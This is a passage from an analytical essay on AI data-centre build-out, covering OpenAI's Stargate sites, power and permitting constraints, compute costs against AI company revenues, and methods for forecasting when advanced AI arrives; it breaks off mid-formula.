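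Much less capacity was running. Twelve days before the announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the Texas site at Abilene at 0.6 GW, including cooling, and the other six American Stargate sites at zero. On 22 April Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, wrote that 200 MW were operational. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power and cut its estimate for the whole facility to about 0.3 GW, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI also rented computing elsewhere, but Stargate, its flagship programme, was supplying only about a fiftieth of the contracted capacity.

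| Stargate site | Planned facility power (GW) | Power source | Completion, as Epoch AI projected in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | On-site gas and grid | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | On-site gas | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | On-site gas | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | On-site, type unknown | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Grid | Q4 2028 |
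| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Grid | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Grid | Unknown |

Together the seven sites would draw over 9 GW, a little less than New York City on its hottest day. The computers would use only part of that power. At Shackelford County, for instance, the developer plans 1.4 GW of IT power, and Epoch AI adds about 0.6 GW because Texas summers are hot and the sealed cooling system uses more electricity than evaporative cooling would.

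The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's largest deal. In August OpenAI (2026) agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT power in Pike County, Ohio, nearly ten times what Epoch AI estimates for Abilene. The 10 GW in the headline of Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, refers to the new energy infrastructure that will support the site. The first 0.8 GW should arrive in 2028, mostly over existing power lines. The rest needs new power stations and transmission lines, and construction will last until 2032. OpenAI starts paying only as SB Energy, the developer, finishes each part. A contract like this is better evidence of future capacity than an announcement, but the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

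### From 1.9 GW to 250 GW

OpenAI's starting point is slightly uncertain. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gives the company's compute as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had 230 MW at the start of 2024, which agrees with Friar, but that it expected to end 2025 with about 2.4 GW. Either OpenAI fell about a fifth short of its expectation, or the two figures measure different things. Friar doesn't say whether hers are averages or year-end figures, or whether they include cooling.

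The difference matters little over eight years. Growth from 1.9 GW to 250 GW requires capacity to multiply each year by:

(250/1.9)^(1/8) ≈ 1.84

That is 84% a year, or 79% from a start of 2.4 GW.

| Year | Steady path to 250 GW | What OpenAI has reported, planned or aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 3.5 | |
| 2027 | 6.4 | "Low-double-digit range" |
| 2028 | 11.8 | |
| 2029 | 21.8 | |
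| 2030 | 40 | 30 |
| 2031 | 74 | |
| 2032 | 136 | |
| 2033 | 250 | 250 |

OpenAI's capacity tripled in each of the past two years, so growth of 84% a year would be a slowdown. But OpenAI added only 1.3 GW in 2025, and at a steady 84% it would have to add 114 GW in 2033 alone. That is nearly as much as the 118 GW that BloombergNEF expects all data centres in the United States to reach in 2030.

The plan for 30 GW comes from a memo that OpenAI sent to investors in April 2026, as it and its rival Anthropic prepared to go public. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI also expected its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts within a year. Reaching 30 GW in 2030 would require capacity to grow by 74% a year and would still leave the company a quarter below the path to 250 GW. To reach 250 GW, it would then have to double its capacity every year for three years.

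OpenAI had not found all of the 30 GW either. According to the memo quoted in Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI had identified over 8 GW. A source cited in the same article said the company could see how to get another 14 GW, which left about 8 GW to find. The Ohio lease happens to be the same size, but some of its capacity will arrive after 2030.

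By July, Friar was describing the company's aims more cautiously. She wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the "objective is not to build the most infrastructure" but to add the right amount "against credible demand". This makes it hard to treat 250 GW as a firm target.

### Connections, equipment and permits

A developer can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data centre, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In several metropolitan areas, the grid connection alone now takes seven to ten years.

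Many developers therefore build their own power stations, as OpenAI's partners are doing at three or more of the Stargate sites. In November, Texas allowed VoltaGrid to install 620 gas engines at the Shackelford site, with a capacity of 2,582 MW. Its earlier permit was for 210 engines, which would have met less than half of the site's needs, according to Thomas (2026), who writes for Cleanview, a company that sells data on such projects. However, Latitude Media reported early in the year that only 3% of the large data centres due in 2026 would rely entirely on their own power.

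Developers who generate power on site can avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they then have to wait for equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that customers who ordered jet-engine turbines in 2025 should expect them between 2028 and 2030. Large transformers are also scarce. One small part, a bushing for the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage, takes three to five years to arrive, and the transformer cannot work without it. Several of the largest electrical manufacturers have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead, and a new factory takes two to three years to open. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold their place. This favours companies with plenty of cash, and Sightline Climate, which tracks energy projects, finds the longest delays among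 smaller and newer developers.

Permits can hold up even a well-funded project. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where the developers planned two gas plants. They proposed to keep each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, because a plant that can emit more counts as a major source and faces a stricter review. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons a year. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, the officials ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July.

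Oracle then withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, which emit far less. But fuel cells also run on gas, and all of it had to come through one unbuilt pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May federal regulators demanded a full study of other routes, and the pipeline company replied that no other route was workable.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis now expect OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico to get its first power in 2029. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity there in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, projects about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the site in the last quarter of 2028. The SemiAnalysis account is the most convincing because it is the only one that explains how gas would reach the site. A settlement over the gas route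 could still bring its 2029 date forward.

### Local opposition

Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which also lists contested sites. In November, about 40 localities had data centres on the ballot, and by the morning after the election about 28 measures against them had passed, according to Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*. Most of the bans apply above a certain size. Sunbury, Ohio, for example, banned sites over 25 MW, which still allows an ordinary server building but not an AI campus.

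In June Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that such measures mostly affect places with no serious projects. Maine, for example, had less than 5 MW planned when its legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed. The November votes weaken this argument. Trenton, Ohio, passed a ban while Amazon was building a 250 MW site there, and the mayor of Hubbard said that a proposed 300 MW project was dead. These losses are small compared with Altman's 250 GW, but the opposition has also reached the state governments that issue permits. The governor of Texas paused new grid connections for data centres in August, and the state stopped approving on-site gas plants for two months in the autumn. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected to succeed him, promised during her campaign to pause all data-centre permits until new safeguards were in place. She has since said that she cannot stop sites that already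 hold permits, which gives developers a strong reason to get theirs before she takes office in January.

OpenAI's public and private reactions differed. Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reported Friar's statement that the company would press ahead with its American plans. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that executives had met the day after the election to discuss whether to revise their capacity expectations for 2027. They had announced no decision. On the Thursday OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment of the campuses it owns and operates, and to post financial guarantees so that other customers don't pay for a project that fails. The promise doesn't cover most of the sites OpenAI uses, because other companies own them, although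 SB Energy has made a similar promise about grid costs in Ohio.

### Gas plants or spare capacity

Denning (2025), in *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible*, a column for Bloomberg Opinion, argues that nobody could build enough power stations to supply 250 GW of data centres by 2033. His calculation, in the full text reprinted by the Taipei Times (2025), starts from the fastest sustained rate at which the United States has added gas plants in the past 15 years, 12.5 GW a year. Doubling that rate immediately would add 200 GW in eight years. That would support less than 200 GW of data centres, because turbines need downtime and data centres run around the clock. OpenAI's competitors also want dozens of gigawatts each.

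The Shackelford permit shows how large that last allowance can be. The site will have 1.4 GW of computing and about 2.6 GW of engines, or 1.84 GW of generation for each gigawatt of computing. If every site were built that way, 250 GW of computing would need about 460 GW of power plants, more than twice what Denning's doubled rate would provide. This is an extreme case, because sites with a grid connection need fewer spare engines.

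But the 15-year window makes the historical record look worse than it is. Denning mentions that Americans built more than 200 GW of gas plants in the first decade of this century, an average of over 20 GW a year, which is close to the rate he treats as barely imaginable. Demand then stalled and many of the owners went bankrupt, which may make investors slower to repeat it. He also compares Altman's whole 250 GW target with American gas plants, although it would be spread over several countries and could use other kinds of power. His argument works well against a plan that relies only on gas plants in the US, but it doesn't show that 250 GW is impossible with other power sources or in other countries.

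Varun Sivaram agrees that the grid can't supply OpenAI's projects as they now stand, but he thinks most of the electricity is already available. He told Colvin (2025), in *Companies like OpenAI are sucking up power at a historic rate*, that a grid is like a motorway with a few hours of heavy traffic a month. American demand averages only about 61% of its peak, so a data centre that cut its consumption during the busiest hours could connect without new power plants. It could pause a training run, or send users' requests to a site in a region with cooler weather. Sivaram says this would be necessary less than 2% of the time, and that if all AI data centres did it, "we could achieve Sam Altman's global goal today".

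Sivaram has a commercial interest in flexible data centres, as the founder of Emerald AI, which sells software for them and counts Nvidia among its investors. Emerald AI and Oracle tried the approach on a hot day in Phoenix and reported that they had cut power use without harming the computing. Denning also supports the idea, citing researchers at Duke University who found that flexible data centres could free about 100 GW of existing American capacity. In Crux's *The trillion-dollar collision between AI and the grid*, Sivaram puts the amount at 100 GW or more.

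A hundred gigawatts is 40% of the 250 GW goal, so on that figure Sivaram's claim that the goal could be reached today depends on finding the other 150 GW abroad. A hundred gigawatts would still cover OpenAI's planned 30 GW three times over, though other companies would be competing for the same power.

A data centre loses little by giving up two per cent of the year, or about a week. If doing so let it open twelve months sooner, it would take fifty years to lose the time it had gained, and its chips last about five. Utilities have begun to write such terms into contracts. OpenAI's planned site in Georgia, Project Camellia, would take 3.2 GW from the local utility, which could cut up to 1 GW of that when demand is high. A developer that accepts such terms still has to wait for the transformers and power lines at the site itself.

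### Requests for 410 GW in Texas

Estimates of future capacity based on connection requests are very large. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, although Texan demand has never exceeded about 85 GW. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the requested capacity, or about 357 GW.

Few of these projects have customers or money. Developers often apply for several sites at once and drop the slower ones later. Landowners also apply, because a place in the queue raises the value of their land. The queue therefore includes many projects that applicants hope for but that may never be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge that 311 GW of the Texan requests are phantom demand. If they are right, about 46 GW of the data-centre requests are serious, which is still more than half of Texas's peak electricity demand.

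A recent Texas law tries to separate speculative requests from serious ones. Applicants must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts to their power supply in emergencies. Speculative requests have slowed since. The fee can't be the main reason, because it is tiny compared with the $31.2 billion that Abilene cost. The site requirement may matter more, because a developer applying in five places at once would find it harder to prove control of every site.

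The gap between inquiries and commitments is similar across the country. Denning quotes an analyst who counted 121 GW of data centres that utilities had in planning or construction in 2025, and another 601 GW of inquiries. By early 2026, new large customers of all kinds had signed construction or supply agreements for 195 GW, or 26% of peak national demand, according to Solar Builder's *U.S. data center development slows in Q1*. Signed agreements are firmer than inquiries, but in the mid-Atlantic region, home to the country's largest grid, the same source rates only a little over a third of the pipeline as high-confidence. The flow of new projects can also change quickly. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before (Munis, 2026).

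### Counting chillers from above

Companies rarely publish how much capacity they have running, so outsiders estimate it from photographs. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and a building can't run more chips than its cooling equipment can serve. That equipment usually stands outdoors, so an analyst who knows roughly how much heat each chiller removes can count the chillers on a satellite image and estimate an upper limit on the building's power.

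Epoch AI combines this method with other clues to date each building at Abilene. In September 2025 the first building had its chillers in place and rows of parked cars beside it, while construction equipment still surrounded the second. A nearby substation could supply 200 MW, enough for only those two buildings. A filing with Texas regulators gave the second building's expected completion date, and images from January were consistent with it. Epoch AI's figures can also be checked against company statements. In September 2026 Oracle said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, which matches the 103 MW per building that Epoch AI had already been using.

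SemiAnalysis used the same kind of evidence to check a New Jersey site that DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. An image from 15 December showed that workers were still installing the chillers for the second 25 MW, so only about 25 MW could have been running. Suppliers had delivered late, and fitting out the building took much longer than putting up its walls. SemiAnalysis still considers the pace very fast by industry standards.

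Images can't show whether the chips inside a data centre are switched on, and this has caused Epoch AI's most visible errors. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete on 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI counted them as running from 1 April. After Oracle's post, it moved the date to late May. The original date was wrong by less than two months, but it made Epoch AI's published figure twice the real one for those weeks. Epoch AI also moved its expected date for the last two buildings from July to November. It cut the planned total for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert pointed out that some of the buildings had other uses.

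These corrections are few and all come from one month, but each one lowered an estimate or delayed a date. We would expect the original estimates to be too high and the dates too early, because a building that looks finished is easy to mistake for a working one. On a fast-growing site, a two-month error can double the apparent capacity, though it hardly matters over several years.

The figure of 824 MW for Abilene has a similar weakness. Oracle has confirmed 618 MW. Epoch AI assumes that the last two buildings began operating on 1 November. It based this date on the eighth building, which in March looked about as far along as the third had in September, seven months before the third was thought to have started. Epoch AI has since moved the third building's start to late May, about eight months after September, which would move the eighth's to late November. Even if both buildings are running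 now, the site took about two and a half years to reach full size after workers began to clear land in May 2024, with experienced companies and some power already available.

### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026 Sightline Climate forecast that 30 to 50% of the large data-centre capacity due worldwide that year would be late. It had listed 777 projects of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, totalling 190 GW. In March, Sightline Climate (2026) reported that about 140 of these, with a combined capacity of at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. Only 5 GW of that was under construction. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, even though building a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months. Developers had not disclosed the power source for a quarter of the projects.

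Results from 2025 gave the forecast some support. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported that, of 110 projects due that year, 26% were late and developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%.

Sightline's forecast still implied a record year. If 30% to 50% of the 16 GW slipped, about 8 to 11 GW would start running, compared with the record of nearly 6 GW set in 2025. The firm had also recorded only nine cancellations. Its construction data, however, suggest a worse year than it predicted, because the 11 GW without visible work is 69% of the total. Sightline must have expected some of those projects to start late and finish fast, or to have begun work it could not see.

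In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's figures in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Within days, technology sites were reporting that half of the country's planned data centres faced delay or cancellation. These reports left out that the figure applied only to projects due in 2026, and they emphasised cancellations more than Sightline's nine cases justify.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline's sample was at fault. They said it was mainly large, publicly announced projects, many from developers who have never built a data centre. One company announced a 5 GW campus in Texas with its first 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. Another planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW site in 2026, but some public trackers counted all 1.2 GW as due that year. Sightline counted about 5 GW under construction in the United States, whereas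 SemiAnalysis counted more than that for the two largest cloud companies alone.

Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for colocation, where a developer builds the site and rents it out. The firm sells this forecast, so it has an interest in calling free alternatives "vibe-coded", its term for work that somebody has left to an AI without checking. A forecast can also be stable and still be wrong. But the small revisions do show that SemiAnalysis had already expected most of the delays in the news, and had placed those projects in 2028 or later.

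The two firms can both be right because they measure the reliability of different things. A figure like Sightline's is useful for judging how far to trust a developer's announced date. SemiAnalysis's method is better for estimating how much computing will exist at the end of the year, because it starts from sites with land, power and equipment and gives little weight to announcements.

A third firm, SynMax, judged from satellite images in April that OpenAI's sites in Shackelford and Milam counties were behind schedule. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy denied it. The disagreement is partly about what the schedule covered. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the Shackelford project, but according to Epoch AI, the developer had promised only the first of ten buildings by then, with its shell and systems complete and ready for the tenant to fill. Roofing on that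 building was under way in mid-April. SynMax thought one building could be finished by the end of 2026 but that 2027 was more realistic. The full site could not have opened in 2026 because, until 19 November, its power plant had a permit for less than half of the electricity the site needs.

Measuring how much data centre capacity started running in 2026 would test both forecasts. Sightline's fails if less than 8 GW or more than about 11 GW of the 16 GW on its list is working by 31 December. SemiAnalysis keeps most of its figures for paying customers, but it has published one checkable prediction, that the cloud company CoreWeave will have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of the year. CoreWeave has given its investors the same number.

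## What the build-out costs and what revenue would pay for it

If the Abilene site is typical, a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $38 billion to build and equip. This is Epoch AI's $31.2 billion estimate of the site's cost divided by its 824 MW of IT power. Epoch AI assigns the same $3.9 billion cost to each of the eight buildings, so the site provides only one estimate of the price.

At this price, the 30 GW that OpenAI plans to have by 2030 would cost about $1.1 trillion. If the 30 GW includes cooling, the cost drops to about $1 trillion. Altman's 250 GW would cost about $9.5 trillion.

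### Renting and building

OpenAI expects to spend less than $1.1 trillion by 2030. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company had told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, down from $1.4 trillion (ForkLog, *OpenAI Reduces Spending Plans by $800 Billion Amid Stargate Project Setback*). By July, the figure in an investor presentation was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

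OpenAI rents most of its computing, so these totals can't be compared directly with a construction cost. At Abilene, for example, Oracle had to buy the chips before OpenAI could use them, while OpenAI pays for them over several years. If a site opens in 2029, most of its rent falls due after 2030, so it isn't part of OpenAI's figure. Rent also covers electricity, maintenance and the owner's profit, which aren't construction costs.

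As a rough estimate, an owner who wants to recover $38 billion per gigawatt over five years and earn a 10% return each year has to charge about $11.4 billion a year for each gigawatt, plus electricity. That fits Amodei's estimate of $10 to $15 billion a year in his interview with Patel. If OpenAI grows by a constant percentage each year, from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, it will use 51 gigawatt-years of capacity over that period. At $11.4 billion each, that costs about $580 billion before electricity.

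The February figure of $600 billion is therefore consistent with a construction cost of $1.1 trillion. The July figure of $856 billion would mean either paying nearly $17 billion a year per gigawatt or adding capacity sooner than on the steady path.

### The revenue a trillion dollars needs

Whoever pays for the chips, customers eventually have to cover the cost if the investment is to break even. The yearly revenue this takes is:

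revenue = capital × (1/lifetime + required return) / margin

The first term in the brackets replaces the equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete, and the second pays the investors. The margin is the share of revenue left after running costs, such as salaries and electricity, but before any payment for the equipment. With $1 trillion of capital, a five-year lifetime, a 10% return and a 50% margin, the calculation is:

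$1 trillion × (0.2 + 0.1) / 0.5 = $600 billion a year

| Lifetime of the equipment | Revenue needed at a 50% margin | Revenue needed at a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $867 billion | $619 billion |
| 4 years | $700 billion | $500 billion |
| 5 years | $600 billion | $429 billion |
| 6 years | $533 billion | $381 billion |
| 8 years | $450 billion | $321 billion |

The formula's result is slightly too high because it applies the 10% to the full trillion every year, even after the owner has recovered part of it. Equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, would lower the $600 billion to about $528 billion.

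Investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. Based on figures in Ma (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone planned up to $520 billion of capital spending for 2026, some of it for things other than AI. By the formula, five years of investment at $1 trillion a year would need about $3 trillion of yearly revenue.

A chip's economic life lasts only as long as it earns more than it costs to run, which can be much shorter than how long it works. Anthropic's chip leases run about five years, which suggests an economic life of about that length. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that some of the company's power contracts run for 20 years. Buildings and power lines also outlast the chips, so five years is probably too short for the whole site.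 But if newer chips push rents down quickly, older chips may not cover their running costs for even five years.

A margin of 50% may be too low. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its other operating costs came to about 30% of revenue, leaving roughly 70% to pay for computing. Part of that 70% pays for electricity, so the margin as the formula defines it is a little lower.

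### What customers pay now

Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because it had to file them with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion the quarter before and $1.382 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A full year at the third-quarter rate would bring in about $68 billion.

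Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.6 in a year.

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of September. The press had earlier reported $70 billion. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure followed Anthropic's accounting method. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales.

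The two companies had about the same annualized revenue under Anthropic's method. Shares in AI companies fell when the lower figure came out (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), although customers were paying the same amount under either method.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the $50 billion was 77% more than a year earlier. OpenAI told investors in February that it expected more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030, half from consumers and half from businesses. To reach that, it needs to grow by a little under 60% a year, which is slower than its recent pace. However, on the steady path to 30 GW, rent alone would be about $260 billion in 2030. That would leave very little for staff and other costs, so OpenAI would need cheaper computing, more revenue or more money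 from investors.

Nvidia's sales are much larger than the revenue of either OpenAI or Anthropic. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put the chipmaker's latest quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre sales would be about $430 billion a year, more than three times the two companies' combined annualised revenue. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI.

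But Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, and it would be just as high if they were all overestimating demand. Suppliers also fund some of that spending. Nvidia and Amazon took part in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March, and OpenAI buys computing from both.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Those who call AI a bubble argue that companies are paying for capacity whose cost they can recover only if revenue keeps growing very fast. Anthropic's contracts expose it to this risk because it has to pay for much of its computing whether or not anyone uses it, while many of its customers can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. Kahn found that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use.

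In June, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's own commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter level, so Anthropic must keep growing to cover these payments from revenue. If revenue grew by 47% for one more quarter and then stayed flat, the payments would take about 71% of revenue over those 12 months.

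If Anthropic couldn't pay, other companies would lose money too. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The owners of the leased sites use its promise to pay to raise money. Where a power contract runs for 20 years and the chips for five, somebody also has to find customers for three more generations of chips.

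OpenAI is in a weaker position. It had more than $665 billion of commitments in July, and it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, about 24 times Anthropic's. In the July presentation, OpenAI's projected cash burn was $278 billion, more than twice what it raised in March.

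Optimists reply that revenue is growing fast enough to pay these bills. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic profitable and notes its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He treats its reported loss of about $80 billion as an accounting effect, because Anthropic's rising value had increased the recorded cost of its convertible notes. The company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

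The third-quarter results, which came out after Mowshowitz wrote, only partly support him. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, and without them the company would have made about $1.4 billion. Its cash, short-term investments and credit line totaled $146.6 billion, enough to pay the coming year's computing bill twice.

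Anthropic also reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total, even after allowing for those who left. This is good evidence that they find the product useful, but it doesn't commit them to keep spending, and larger bills give them more reason to look for a cheaper model.

The evidence on whether chips are scarce is mixed. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter at prices well above those in its long contracts, which suggests capacity was scarce. More recently, The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rents. Lower rents would help AI companies that need more computing but hurt the chips' owners, who have to recover $38 billion a gigawatt. The bubble could therefore burst for the owners while AI companies' revenue was still growing.

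### A year too early

In February Amodei explained to Patel why he wasn't buying more computing capacity. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annualised $10 billion. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so he would have to order the capacity before he knew whether the revenue would come. A five-year contract at $1 trillion a year would cost $5 trillion.

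He said Anthropic could not survive a purchase on that scale even with revenue of $800 billion. If growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, or the forecast were wrong by a year, "then you go bankrupt". He had therefore bought enough for strong growth, but not for continued tenfold growth every year.

The figures since then support his caution. If revenue grows by 47% again in the last quarter of 2026, it will reach an annualised $100 billion, the level the tenfold path requires. Another year of 47% quarterly growth would bring it to about $460 billion, less than half of the trillion-dollar bill. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses revenue as one way to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, also expected the tenfold growth to slow.

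Amodei described the choice with a simplified example. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to research, and the company makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is lower than expected, more of the computing goes to research and the profit shrinks, reaching zero when demand is a third lower. He concluded that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it.

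Anthropic's third quarter was an exception to that rule. The company needed more computing capacity than its long-term contracts supplied, so it bought extra at a high price, and its margin fell. Underestimating demand is therefore costly too, though a company can survive an expensive quarter more easily than $5 trillion of contracts.

Patel doubted that the profits in the example would last. Amodei had argued that each model earns back its training cost, and that companies lose money only because they are already training a much larger one. Patel replied that a company that stopped training would lose its customers to better models within months, so training is a permanent cost. Amodei expects that cost to level off once companies can't afford to keep multiplying it. If it doesn't level off, revenue growth alone won't make the companies profitable.

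Patel also thought that anyone who really expected a "country of geniuses" within a year or two would buy far more computing, but someone who is 80% sure of a date can sensibly refuse a purchase that would ruin the company in the other 20% of cases. Amodei's restraint does show that he isn't sure enough of any particular year to stake Anthropic on it. Ma quotes him as saying that the AI could come in one to two years and trillions in revenue one to five years after that, although he was sceptical of five. Together, those ranges put the revenue anywhere from early 2028 to early 2033.

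Anthropic's contracts are consistent with that uncertainty. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. A company with a few hundred billion dollars of revenue could afford this, and one with trillions would need much more computing. Amodei nevertheless told Patel that he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions in revenue before 2030. To reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to grow about 2.3-fold every year.

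## How dates for advanced AI are estimated

Amodei had to guess when powerful AI would arrive before he could decide how much computing power to order. Forecasters try to improve on such guesses by surveying researchers, pooling many people's opinions, studying market prices, or extending a trend until it reaches some threshold. Their published dates range from 2027 to 2116, and much of that range comes from different definitions of advanced AI. The dates have also changed a lot in the past few years, usually to earlier ones.

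### Surveys of researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when various milestones would have an even chance of being reached. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour.

These dates are hard to reconcile because every job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every job. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including the time firms would need to deploy the machines. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the wording is the most likely cause of the 69-year gap. A researcher who reads "task" may think of translating a page, while one who reads "labour" may think of everything a nurse does in a week. Even with a single definition, asking the question differently can move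 the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The answers also change quickly. Similar questions asked a year earlier had produced medians of 2060 and 2164, which are 13 and 48 years later than the newer ones. Sarma and colleagues mention an analysis of older predictions which found, from limited data, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked. The 2047 median, which was 24 years away, falls within that range.

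Researchers also disagree widely about narrower questions. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. Alpöge and Claude have since proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

### Forecasting platforms and bond prices

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can post a prediction, and the site scores it once the answer is known. Between 2020 and early 2026, the site's combined forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033. The forecast reflects news sooner than a yearly survey can, and Metaculus users have a good record on well-defined short-term questions.

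The site needs precise criteria to score predictions, and its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions, which probably makes its predicted date earlier. Skill at short-term questions may also not carry over to an unprecedented event. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the forecasters with the best records in geopolitics, underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. In real-money markets, a bet on a distant date ties up cash for years, so few people make one, and a rich trader with a stake in AI can move the price.

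The market for government bonds is far too large for that. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect advanced AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more. A standard formula in economics is:

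real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

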